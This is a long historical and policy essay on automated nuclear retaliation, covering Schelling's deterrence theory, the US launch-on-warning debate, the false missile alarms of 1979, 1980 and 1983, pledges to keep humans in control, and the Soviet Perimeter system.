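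Schelling's alternative was a "threat that leaves something to chance". A state creates a risk of war that neither side fully controls, rather than promising to start one, much as someone might rock a boat to make the other passenger row. In the purest version, a government sets up a black box with a roulette wheel inside. Each day the wheel spins, and on an unlucky number the box starts a total war. The government shows the opponent that the box will keep running until the government's demands are met, and that nobody can switch it off before then.

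The weekly odds have to be low because the box may go off while the opponent is still complying. At 1% a week, an opponent that needs ten weeks to withdraw its troops faces a total risk of just under 10%. At 10% a week the total is 65%, and the threat probably does more harm than any good it could achieve. Schelling thought the box might be less risky the more automatic it was. An opponent gains nothing by holding out if nobody can stop the box, but if it thinks the owner might lose their nerve and stop it, it has a reason to wait while the risk adds up.

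States can make threats of this kind without a machine. Schelling thought the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky. Sending troops into a place where fighting might spread creates a chance of a larger war, partly because governments under pressure don't fully control their decisions. A machine makes the risk more explicit and, if people believe its owner, harder to withdraw.

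Whether this is defence or blackmail depends on the demand. Schelling distinguished between threats that stop an opponent from starting something and threats that make it act. A driver who parks across a road leaves the next driver to choose whether to collide, but a driver who wants a parked car to move has to drive at it. A launch system that responds only to nuclear explosions on its owner's territory is like the parked car. The same missiles and computers become a tool of blackmail if the owner reprograms them to launch unless a neighbour gives up a province by a deadline. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* warns that states may automate launch procedures, or threaten to, because they think it will give them a coercive advantage. It also predicts that the states that most fear losing their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept risky automation. The governments most likely to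 build such a system may therefore have the least reliable forces.

### Why a promise in software is hard to check

To calm an opponent, a government has to make believable promises that its system will retaliate after a real attack and that it won't fire without one. A test launch can support the first promise, but, as Borning argued, no test can reproduce the crisis conditions that matter for the second.

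Schelling saw this difficulty in agreements about warning systems long before modern software. The important settings are rules for future decisions, such as how long a commander will wait to be sure. Inspectors can't see these rules the way they can see a radar. A violation may also stay hidden until it causes a war, when it is too late to complain.

Software makes the difficulty worse. An inspector can count missiles and measure silos, but one line of a program may determine whether a computer launches after a single radar contact or only after several nuclear explosions. The owner could change that line an hour after the inspector leaves. Letting the opponent read the whole program would be dangerous too, because it would show them which signals to fake or block. Keeping the program secret helps protect the system from such sabotage but leaves the opponent less reassured.

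Schelling's solution was to make changes that the other side can see. Two countries could place their missiles farther apart, which would make them less accurate against silos, or build forces that are visibly unsuited to a surprise attack. The richer country might pay for the other's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because they can't do business otherwise. A country can similarly gain by making itself less able to surprise its opponent, if the opponent can see that it has done so.

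A third country makes such agreements harder. If A and B also fear an attack by C, they have less reason to make their warning systems less sensitive, even though doing so would still make them less likely to attack each other by mistake. Schelling compared A and B to two armed watchmen in one building who would both be safer if they were slower to shoot, but also have to think about burglars.

### Machines that react to each other

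When two opponents, A and B, both have automatic systems, each system's output becomes the other's input. Suppose A's system responds to any hostile act with one 80% as severe, and B's responds with one 50% more severe. If B begins with an act of severity 10, A responds at 8, B at 12, A at 9.6 and B at 14.4. Each round multiplies the severity by 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2. After ten rounds, B's action is about six times as severe as its first.

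The exchange dies out if the product of the two factors is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Schelling's two warning systems settle down under a similar condition, which is that the product of the two sides' responses to each other is less than 1. Engineers who tested only A's system would miss the instability that Raushenbakh feared. They would think the system safe because it always answers with less than it receives, and they couldn't calculate the product of the two factors without knowing B's, which B has good reasons to hide.

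The arithmetic is the same at any speed, but people can interrupt the exchange only if the rounds are slow enough. If officials need half a day for each round, ten rounds take five days, and somebody can telephone the other capital. At one round a second, they take ten seconds. The defence analyst Paul Scharre has called this possibility a "flash war", by analogy with the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, which Scharre co-wrote, warns that even conventional autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation, because states will feel they have to fight at machine speed.

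One remedy is to limit what the machines may do on their own. If each system can jam a radar or move aircraft out of danger but needs a person's approval to fire, the exchange stops escalating at that limit, and people have time to find out what started it. This helps only if both sides have such a limit, or if the side that has one can withstand what the other side's machine does in the meantime.

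Somebody might also start the exchange on purpose. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* noted in 2019 that false data could make neural networks misidentify their inputs while reporting high confidence, and that nobody had a complete solution. The paper judged such systems too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. A government has little reason to trick an opponent's system into launching missiles at its own territory, but it might trigger a smaller automatic response to learn how the system works or to make the opponent look like the aggressor. It could also cause repeated false alarms until the opponent switched the system off.

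A third party that wants the two sides to fight might stage an attack and leave its origin unclear. Schelling credited the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns with work on this problem. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article in an American air force magazine, Schelling again argued for forces that could survive an attack, so that they wouldn't have to "go off like a match" in a fireworks factory when the warning lights start flashing.

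Two rival governments may adopt such machines even if both would be safer without them. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models based on game theory, describes a race to build autonomous strike drones. Both rivals would be better off under a strict limit that each could verify, but either gains an advantage by going ahead while the other holds back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Schelling's warning systems lead to the same dilemma. In the drone scenario, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons. One answer from each model is weak evidence of how either would behave in general, and the test concerns whether to build the weapons, not when to fire them.

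### When the models favour automation

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) distinguishes crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and by how far leaders can control escalation. Automation can affect both, and not always in the same direction.

Guaranteeing a response weakens an opponent's incentive to strike first if the opponent knows about the system, believes it would survive an attack, and trusts it not to fire by mistake. The guarantee works best when the system waits for the effects of an attack instead of responding to a warning, and when its owner doesn't also buy weapons suited to a surprise attack.

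Automation strengthens the incentive to strike first if the system fires on ambiguous signals and the opponent thinks it can disable the system by attacking first. It weakens control over escalation if two systems respond to each other with increasing force, or if a threat continues after the opponent has started to back down. A secret guarantee does not affect the opponent's calculation, although it may still calm the side that has it.

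## The record of the launch-on-warning debate

In the late 1950s, US officials began to worry that a Soviet attack could destroy American missiles before a president had time to use them. Some wanted to launch faster, and others wanted forces that could survive an attack so that the president could wait. In the papers released so far, hardly anybody proposed letting a machine give the order.

Officials wrote most of these papers in secret for each other, so the papers are good evidence of motives, but not of how a president would behave in a real attack.

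### A missile cannot turn back

In 1958 President Eisenhower approved Positive Control, a system that let bombers take off on a warning and circle near Soviet territory until ordered to attack or go home. Burr (2001) points out in *Launch on Warning* that no such holding action was possible for missiles.

In June 1959, Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser, proposed to Eisenhower that the United States get earlier warning of an attack and respond faster. He said infrared sensors could detect Soviet rockets soon after launch, which would leave time to fire American missiles "before they are destroyed".

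Doubts followed within about a year. NATO's commander, Lauris Norstad, wanted a missile force that could react two to five minutes after a warning. Gerard Smith, head of policy planning at the State Department, asked why the force would need to react instantly if it could also survive an attack, as Norstad wanted. In July 1960 the planning board of the National Security Council doubted that the United States should ever launch missiles on a warning alone, because nobody could recall them. The board wanted a reliable "bomb alarm", a network of sensors that would report actual nuclear explosions, though waiting for explosions makes sense only if enough weapons will survive them.

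Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, took both sides at different times. In 1961 he assured a senator that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning, consult the president and launch all the bombers on alert and some of the Atlas missiles. Burr doubts this, because crews could launch an Atlas quickly only if it was already fuelled and on alert.

When General Bernard Schriever argued that new warning satellites would make launch on warning possible, McNamara was reportedly furious. According to a witness, he said that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that took 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The only source for this is an interview with the witness years later, but the account fits McNamara's decision in August 1962 not to deploy the satellites, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important. His solution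 was to have missiles that could survive an attack, although he eventually settled for 1,000 Minutemen.

The technology for a fast launch arrived anyway. In October 1962 the Air Force told Kennedy that the first 20 Minutemen, once on normal alert, could all be launched within 30 seconds.

### Satellites revive the idea

By 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, were worried about a "pindown" attack. Soviet submarines would keep exploding warheads high above the missile silos until the more accurate Soviet ICBMs arrived to destroy the silos. Any Minuteman missile launched in the meantime would fly into the radiation. A SAC history called firing on warning "the best military answer", but politically unacceptable. The planners hoped that objections would fade as warning systems improved and presidential procedures became "more streamlined",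 which meant gaining speed partly by shortening the human part of the process.

In 1969, some senators who opposed missile defences also suggested launch on warning as another way to protect the missiles. Lawrence Lynn, a White House aide, prepared a rebuttal that called the idea "dangerous and irresponsible". Half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false. Lynn acknowledged that the new satellites might produce only one false alarm a year, which helps explain why others thought the idea workable. But even one a year is far more than the number of real attacks anyone expected.

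Even a perfect sensor would not have made launch on warning safe. According to Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'*, Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought in 1969 that the policy was "technically viable". But he feared its consequences in a small or accidental Soviet attack as well as in a false alarm. If a single missile had been launched by mistake, the warning would have been correct, but a massive reply would still have been a disaster.

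Launch on warning came up in arms control talks with the Soviet Union in 1970. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, remarked that new warning systems would let governments launch their missiles before an enemy's missiles hit. Smith, now leading the American delegation, asked whether anyone should plan to fire on a "possibly fallible reading" of sensor signals. A Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, told an American counterpart that a military man should know the answer. Smith saw some deterrent value in keeping the Soviet side unsure, but thought the risks were greater.

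Paul Nitze, another member of the delegation, saw three options if the silos became vulnerable. The United States could build a first-strike force, adopt launch on warning, or abandon land-based missiles and rely on submarines. Only relying on submarines would have removed the deadline. Nitze thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis but feared that the country might "be forced" into it. He later campaigned for stronger forces. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he argued that a modest arms treaty would weaken support for modernizing them.

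Harold Brown, who later became defence secretary, also served on the delegation and was more favourable. He thought that an ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive", but he did not recommend it as a doctrine. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, argued that this ability would also give a president the extra option of sending 200 to 300 missiles against military targets away from cities, instead of waiting to see what survived. K. Wayne Smith, a White House analyst, objected that the policy might push either side to act too soon in a crisis.

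### The feasibility study

The government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency asked the contractor McDonnell Douglas whether launch on warning could work. The resulting 1971 report, *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems*, called the danger of a false alarm starting a war "exaggerated". The analysts thought two warning systems based on different physical principles would almost never be wrong in the same way at the same time. They also argued that a serious attack would have to hit bomber bases and command centres in its first few minutes, so nuclear explosions would confirm the warning before any Minuteman left its silo.

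The second argument is stronger, because an explosion is much harder to misread than a signal on a screen. But an attack on the command centres might also prevent the president from sending the order.

A Soviet submarine missile on a flattened trajectory could reach the silos in 10 to 12 minutes, while the first Minuteman would not be ready to launch until 19 minutes after the attack began. Better warning and faster launch crews might cut the 19 minutes to 11 or less. These estimates included no time for the president and other leaders to decide, although in a surprise attack it could take hours to assemble them and establish who was in charge. The analysts thought the only way to guarantee a successful launch was to keep Soviet submarines at least 500 miles from the coast. Even then, the leaders would have had less than two minutes to decide if the missiles flew on flattened trajectories.

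Speed alone could not give a president time to think. But the analysts suggested that launch on warning might still deter an attack, because a Soviet planner wouldn't know how slow the American system was and might not dare to rely on it being too slow to respond.

### Keeping the other side guessing

By the mid-1970s this uncertainty had become one of the main attractions of launch on warning. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Fred Iklé, the director of the arms control agency, called the policy "accident prone" and dangerous. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, answered that command arrangements could ensure that no missile was launched without presidential authority. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added that it was no disadvantage "if we appear irrational to the Soviets". A bluff of this kind does not require the president to decide quickly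 unless the Soviets test it by attacking.

Builder and colleagues at RAND reached a similar position that year. They wanted the United States to have the technical ability to launch under attack, but not to announce a policy of doing so or rely on it for the survival of its deterrent. The Air Force wanted to advertise the ability by launching a Minuteman from California in response to satellite data, but the deputy defence secretary, Robert Ellsworth, cancelled the demonstration.

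The physicist Richard Garwin argued publicly in a 1979–80 journal article that launch under attack could strengthen deterrence. If the silos might be empty when the warheads landed, a Soviet first strike would waste its most accurate weapons. Garwin did not think that a quick reply could disarm the Soviet Union. In a 1987 interview for the television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he said that after a first strike the Soviet Union would surely have put its remaining missiles on launch under attack too, so they would be gone before any American warhead arrived. The main remaining argument for launching early is therefore deterrence, which has already failed by the time a president has to choose.

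Iklé replied in the *Washington Post* in June 1980 with "The Growing Risk of War by Accident". Blair's objection was more about institutions. He was a launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and practised launching on warning about a hundred times while officials in Washington were still debating whether to permit it. In Blair's view, the safeguards weakened once the option was in the war plan, because planners no longer insisted on proof that an attack was in progress. If that is right, an option meant to keep the Soviet Union uncertain also trained American crews to expect a quick launch.

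### "He shouldn't have to do so"

In 1978 Pentagon analysts in the Carter administration agreed that a believable ability to launch under attack might deter the Soviet Union, but they rejected it as a way to preserve the missile force. The president and every possible successor would need to know the warning system thoroughly, and authority would have to pass to a successor within minutes if communications with the president failed. The analysts accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but wrote that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

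The department still kept the option as a temporary measure. It expected land-based missiles to become vulnerable in the early 1980s and stay that way for years, even if work began promptly on a safer way to base them, according to a memo published by the National Security Archive. Brown, by now defence secretary, ordered officials to start implementing a review which said that launch under attack could not replace measures to protect the missiles. On 1 October 1979, a version of the option using only Minuteman missiles entered the war plan.

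Two days later, at four in the morning, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that a radar had reported with high confidence that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

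On 8 October Odom urged Brzezinski to get the new option withdrawn. In his memo, *Launch From Under Attack* (1979), he wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough" and would probably come under attack itself. He also argued that the missiles would hit mostly empty silos and might provoke a major response without achieving much. An early launch could also spoil the president's later options, he added, because its explosions would destroy many of the incoming American warheads if the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later. The memo probably went no further than Brzezinski.

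After more false alarms the following June, Odom proposed a different remedy in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*. He compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted leaders and communications that could survive a very large attack and respond "at a time of our choosing", instead of in the five or ten minutes that NORAD could provide. A machine that guarantees retaliation would serve the same aim, but Odom wanted to achieve it by keeping the president alive and in contact with the forces.

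Officials in the new Reagan administration found in 1981 that a quick launch might not be possible. In one scenario, 3.5 minutes passed between a submarine-launched missile breaking the surface and the first attacks on command and communications. No combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time, even with American forces on high alert.

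Reagan's directive on nuclear policy, NSDD-13, said that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but that Soviet planners should remain very uncertain about the American response. Bombers, which could be recalled, were to be ready to take off as soon as a warning arrived. The directive left it ambiguous whether the United States would also launch its missiles on warning, which it could not undo.

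Congress was meanwhile deciding where to put a large new missile, the MX. The Congressional Research Service (1981) discussed nine proposals for dealing with vulnerable missiles, including launching them on warning, hiding them among many shelters and carrying them on aircraft or small submarines. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, also treated launch under attack as one of the feasible choices. The sensors and communications it required seemed achievable, but leaders would have very little time to decide and might not know the attack's size or purpose. The other approaches would cost more or take longer to build, but they would give the president a reason not to hurry.

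### November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a massive Soviet attack. Software that simulated such an attack for a computer test had somehow entered the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

In an explanation to President Carter that Odom (1979) passed on with *NORAD False Alarm*, Brown said that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. An emergency conference took less than six minutes to conclude that the warning was false, and it never brought in the president.

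A heading in another National Security Archive collection gives a less comforting version, in which NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, that an attack was under way. Blair's eight-minute figure for the worst false alarms also exceeds Brown's six.

Accounts of the military response differ as well. Kimball (2019) wrote that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had done so. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane did take off, the plane without the president. Brown had reason to sound reassuring, but others in the government could easily have exposed a false statement about the alert, so his account of it is probably more reliable than one written 40 years later. The disagreement over timing is harder to settle.

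The most vivid story comes from Robert Gates, then a White House aide, who heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski wanted confirmation before calling Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call him, Odom telephoned again to say that other systems had detected no launches.

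If the story is accurate, Brzezinski used his time to check the warning. But Gates also reports that Brzezinski was already convinced the United States had to hit back, and had told Odom to make sure SAC was launching its planes. Extra minutes help only if the person using them can still change their decision, and here the contrary evidence arrived just in time. The details depend on memory, and even the date is uncertain, since Gates puts the call in November 1979 and Kimball puts it in June 1980.

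The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, was more worried. He wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials had become complacent about them.

### June 1980

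At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, where officers had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered the bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed Soviet ICBMs, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed submarine missiles as well.

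Hart and Goldwater (1980), in their report to the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. NORAD's computers constantly sent the other command posts a test message with the same format as a real attack warning, except that the number of missiles was zero. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had decided that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

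A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated says that the president's command plane taxied into position for take-off. By then the Pentagon's screens had cleared, and a watch officer told the crew to wait. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat, because the launch was standard procedure. People carried out every step of that procedure, but they followed a rule set in advance, much as a machine would.

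NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the error recurred, and SAC's crews ran to their bombers again.

Starting the bombers' engines was easy to undo, and Hart and Goldwater thought it prudent because bombers have only a few minutes to escape an attack. But even a reversible step can alarm an opponent who sees it. Later that month, according to a command history published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commanders not to move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless the sensors directly confirmed the threat. That made a needless alert less likely but could have left the bombers less time to escape a real attack.

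NORAD also automated more of the checking. New programs traced each message to make sure the outgoing version matched the original. An alert sounded at NORAD whenever its computers sent a real attack warning. These changes made errors easier to find without giving a computer any power to respond.

### September 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre south of Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

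Petrov had less evidence than the Americans. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but they couldn't yet have detected missiles fired from the middle of the United States. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new satellites. He was judging what an American president was likely to do, and he later said he had not been certain. A program that followed only the satellite's confidence rating would have reported the attack as real.

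Petrov had no authority to launch, and his superiors might have rejected the warning even if he had reported it as real. The National Security Archive cites disagreement over what they would have done. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the sensors improved, while Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argued that the Soviet Union had no such posture. If Podvig is right, a satellite warning alone was unlikely to lead to a launch.

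### How close was war?

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June 1980 alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. In their view, the system as a whole had worked because people recognized that the computers had produced false information. UPI (2019), by contrast, called the 1979 alarm one of the closer calls of the Cold War.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies accidents in complex organizations, thinks that officials who take comfort from such episodes learn too little from them. A false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis might have led to a more dangerous reaction. Such a coincidence was possible. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles for training, and one seemed threatening enough for the Americans to hold an emergency conference.

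Petrov rejected the 1983 alarm even though it came at a tense time, less than a month after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. That is reassuring, but it is only one case, and Petrov was a warning officer, not a national leader. Hart and Goldwater's verdict therefore seems right about June 1980 but too weak a basis for predicting what would happen in a crisis.

The Senate report also raised the opposite danger, that officers might miss a real attack. The command posts were confused even after officers knew the data were wrong, and the senators asked whether the same people could have recognized a real attack that began with stray signals. Officers who learn to distrust their screens may miss a genuine warning.

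None of these people had an automatic system that guaranteed retaliation, as far as the released records show. They held back because other sensors disagreed or the attack looked implausible. Barrett and colleagues assumed that operators would use extra minutes to look for a fault. These alarms give that assumption some support, but they don't show what a president would do with the same minutes.

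### The debate today

Launch under attack is still an option for the Minuteman III, and according to the Arms Control Association it will remain one for the Sentinel missiles due to replace it from about 2030. The argument over its value has changed little. *Launch Under Attack*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a night in 1984 when a faulty guidance computer made a Minuteman appear to be launching itself, and security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. The article argues that a president could wait because enough silos would survive an attack. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, also in War on the Rocks, replies that the option deters a first strike by creating uncertainty, and that precise conventional weapons also threaten the silos.

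Supporters of AI in warning systems argue that software can combine sensor data faster and so give leaders more time to decide. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for an American "dead hand", an AI-based system with response decisions set in advance, because they thought new weapons would leave a president too little time. Theirs is one of the few public American proposals to automate the response instead of helping humans respond faster.

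The reply is that AI may shorten the time for judgement as well as for analysis. Commanders may come to expect an answer as soon as the software has one, and the president may see only a conclusion where officers once saw conflicting reports. In June 1980 such conflicts revealed the mistake, because SAC could compare data from NORAD's computers with data directly from the sensors. If one program had merged everything into a single assessment, a fault in that program might have been much harder to notice.

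AI could also help find such conflicts. In 1980, a program that compared the NORAD message with the raw sensor data could have flagged the false missiles almost at once. The benefit depends on whether the software shows officers the disagreement or resolves it for them. Outsiders know little about current practice, and the 2011 procedures that Hayes analysed predate today's AI models.

### What governments have promised

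In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of and involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia is not a party to either statement.

In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly voted by a large majority for a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution called for human control and oversight of such systems. The United States and Russia voted against it. General Assembly resolutions of this kind create no legal obligations, even for the states that support them.

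The American-Chinese statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If software identified an attack and recommended a strike, and a president had half a minute to approve it, a human would still have made the decision. The statement sets no minimum time for deliberation and does not require independent sensor data. It also leaves open whether a leader can satisfy it by approving a response before a crisis begins, and it provides no way for either country to check what the other's software does.

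The 2022 pledge is worded more broadly, since "informing" a decision presumably includes the warning and its assessment. But the pledge does not define human involvement, and people can be present without knowing what a machine is doing. On the night of 3 June 1980, the officers on duty at NORAD had no display of what their computers were sending to the other command posts, and they learned about the reported missiles when SAC telephoned to ask about them.

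## Systems and orders that guarantee a later response

In the late 1970s Soviet leaders came to fear "decapitation", an attack that would kill them before they could order retaliation. David Hoffman, author of the Cold War history *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that this fear took hold while NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Nuclear command was so centralized that losing the top leadership and the central command post could have prevented any retaliation.

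Soviet experts also doubted that their missiles and communications would survive an attack. For *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a Soviet missile institute. He said these doubts made striking first in a crisis the basic Soviet position, with launch under attack as a less attractive fallback. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, write that striking first never became official doctrine and that Brezhnev renounced the option in 1980. Striking first and launching under attack both depended on speed, and a reliable way to retaliate later would have weakened the case for them.

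Perimeter was a system meant to guarantee a later response by sending the launch order after the leaders had died or lost contact with their forces.

### How Perimeter worked

In peacetime Perimeter could not launch anything, because the high command had to switch it on first. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes the procedure, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. The General Staff would send a message from its war room to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that normally stopped lower ranks from launching missiles. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Pavel Podvig, adds that the supreme commander must already have authorized this kind of retaliation, probably early in the conflict.

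Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. Surikov's design used seismic, light and radiation sensors. A false satellite reading like the one in 1983 could not have triggered these sensors.

Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about Perimeter for the magazine *Wired*, explained the next step in a radio interview published by KPBS (2009). If the sensors registered an explosion, the system checked whether the leaders were still in contact by trying to reach the Defence Ministry. If it got an answer, it shut itself off. Otherwise, the power to launch passed to junior officers in a bunker, bypassing every rank in between.

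Hoffman described three or four duty officers in a buried globe, working through a checklist to confirm that the leadership had given permission in advance, that they had lost contact with it, and that the sensors had detected nuclear explosions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing Thompson's article, mentions a single man with a launch button.

The officers would have launched command rockets, which carried radio transmitters, rather than firing the nuclear missiles directly. According to Blair, a buried antenna would have sent the order to rocket sites up to 600 miles away. Each rocket would then have flown over the missile fields, broadcasting the launch order and the unlock codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could receive the signal and launch without any action by their crews, even if every cable to the outside world had been cut.

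On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair, one was a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site that relayed a launch order to the other, an SS-18 in Kazakhstan, which flew to Kamchatka. The test showed that the relay worked, but it could not show whether the sensors would detect a nuclear war or what the duty officers would do in one.

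### How automatic it was

Accounts of the last step before launch contradict each other. According to Blair, a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest was automatic. *Dead Hand Revealed* (Rijmenants, 2010) relays an account from Vitalii Kataev, a former defence-industry adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, in which sensors would launch the command rocket by themselves once the leaders had unblocked it.

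Other former officials say that the automatic trigger never existed. Surikov claimed that he designed it and that the institute's director and the Central Committee secretary in charge of military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, then turned it down on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and it "was never realized". General Andrian Danilevich said that the military had explored automatic systems but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But Burr and Savranskaya note that several people interviewed for the same study said the trigger was in place and that leaders would have activated it only in a crisis.

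The most useful evidence is a 1985 memo by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry. Podvig (2006) published part of it in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*. Belyakov complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" that leaders could activate in a crisis. He would probably not have complained if the Soviet Union had just built one. Podvig concludes that the automatic machine never existed and that Perimeter is "just a communication system", a backup for when other lines have failed.

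The chapter in Podvig's book describes an earlier plan in which switching Perimeter on would have started a countdown, and the command rockets would have launched automatically unless an order to stop arrived in time. This would have guaranteed retaliation if the leaders died, while letting them cancel it if the warning proved false. The planners rejected this plan because the order to stop might not get through. The version they apparently deployed requires a person to order the launch.

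These accounts are less independent than they look. Much of the chapter's information came from Blair and from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, and the other witnesses were mostly recalling secret work years later. Even so, a human probably had to take the final step. Belyakov's memo and the statements by Surikov and Danilevich support this, and Hoffman also reports that planners dropped full automation as too risky.

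It is harder to judge how much difference the officers would have made. Unlike a machine, they could have hesitated or refused, but they would have been underground, cut off from their superiors, with little information beyond the sensor readings. If their orders were to launch whenever all three conditions on the checklist were met, they had little more discretion than the crews who launched an American command plane by standard procedure in June 1980.

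### Did Perimeter give anyone more time?

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, who had both worked on Perimeter, told Thompson that it gave leaders more time to decide. According to Thompson's September 2009 article in *Wired*, leaders facing an ambiguous signal could switch the system on and wait. If the radar had picked up a flock of geese, they could switch it off. If the attack was real, somebody would retaliate even after they were dead. Zheleznyakov said the aim was to "cool down" Soviet hotheads. In the radio interview, Thompson said that leaders who might otherwise have had only ten minutes to decide no longer needed to respond at once, and that the system had probably made the world safer.

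Perimeter's design fits this claim. Leaders could activate the system before any explosion, and according to the chapter in Podvig's book, Perimeter's designers expected that the supreme commander might do so at the first signs of an attack. In the model of a single leader, this is the situation in which guaranteeing a later response raises the threshold for responding at once.

However, Perimeter guaranteed only that a launch order would go out, and missiles destroyed in their silos could not be launched. The system could reassure a Soviet leader who feared dying before giving the order, but one who feared losing the missiles still had as much reason to launch early. How much Perimeter helped therefore depended on how many missiles would survive, and Surikov's interview suggests that Soviet experts were pessimistic about that.

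The Soviet Union also kept working on faster responses. In the 1970s it began an extensive programme to make launch on warning possible. The chapter calls launch on warning the main option in Soviet doctrine, although Podvig has argued elsewhere that the country had no such posture. The military may have seen Perimeter as a reason to wait, but it did not let the system replace the ability to launch quickly.

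A later remark by a Russian general raises the same doubt. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a news report about an interview with Viktor Yesin, who led the missile forces' main staff in the 1990s. Perimeter has been modernized, according to the report, yet Yesin said that if American missiles were deployed in Europe, Russia would have "no choice" but to adopt a doctrine of striking first. Yesin had retired and was partly making a threat, but he evidently did not think a modernized Perimeter would let Russia wait calmly while facing short-range missiles.

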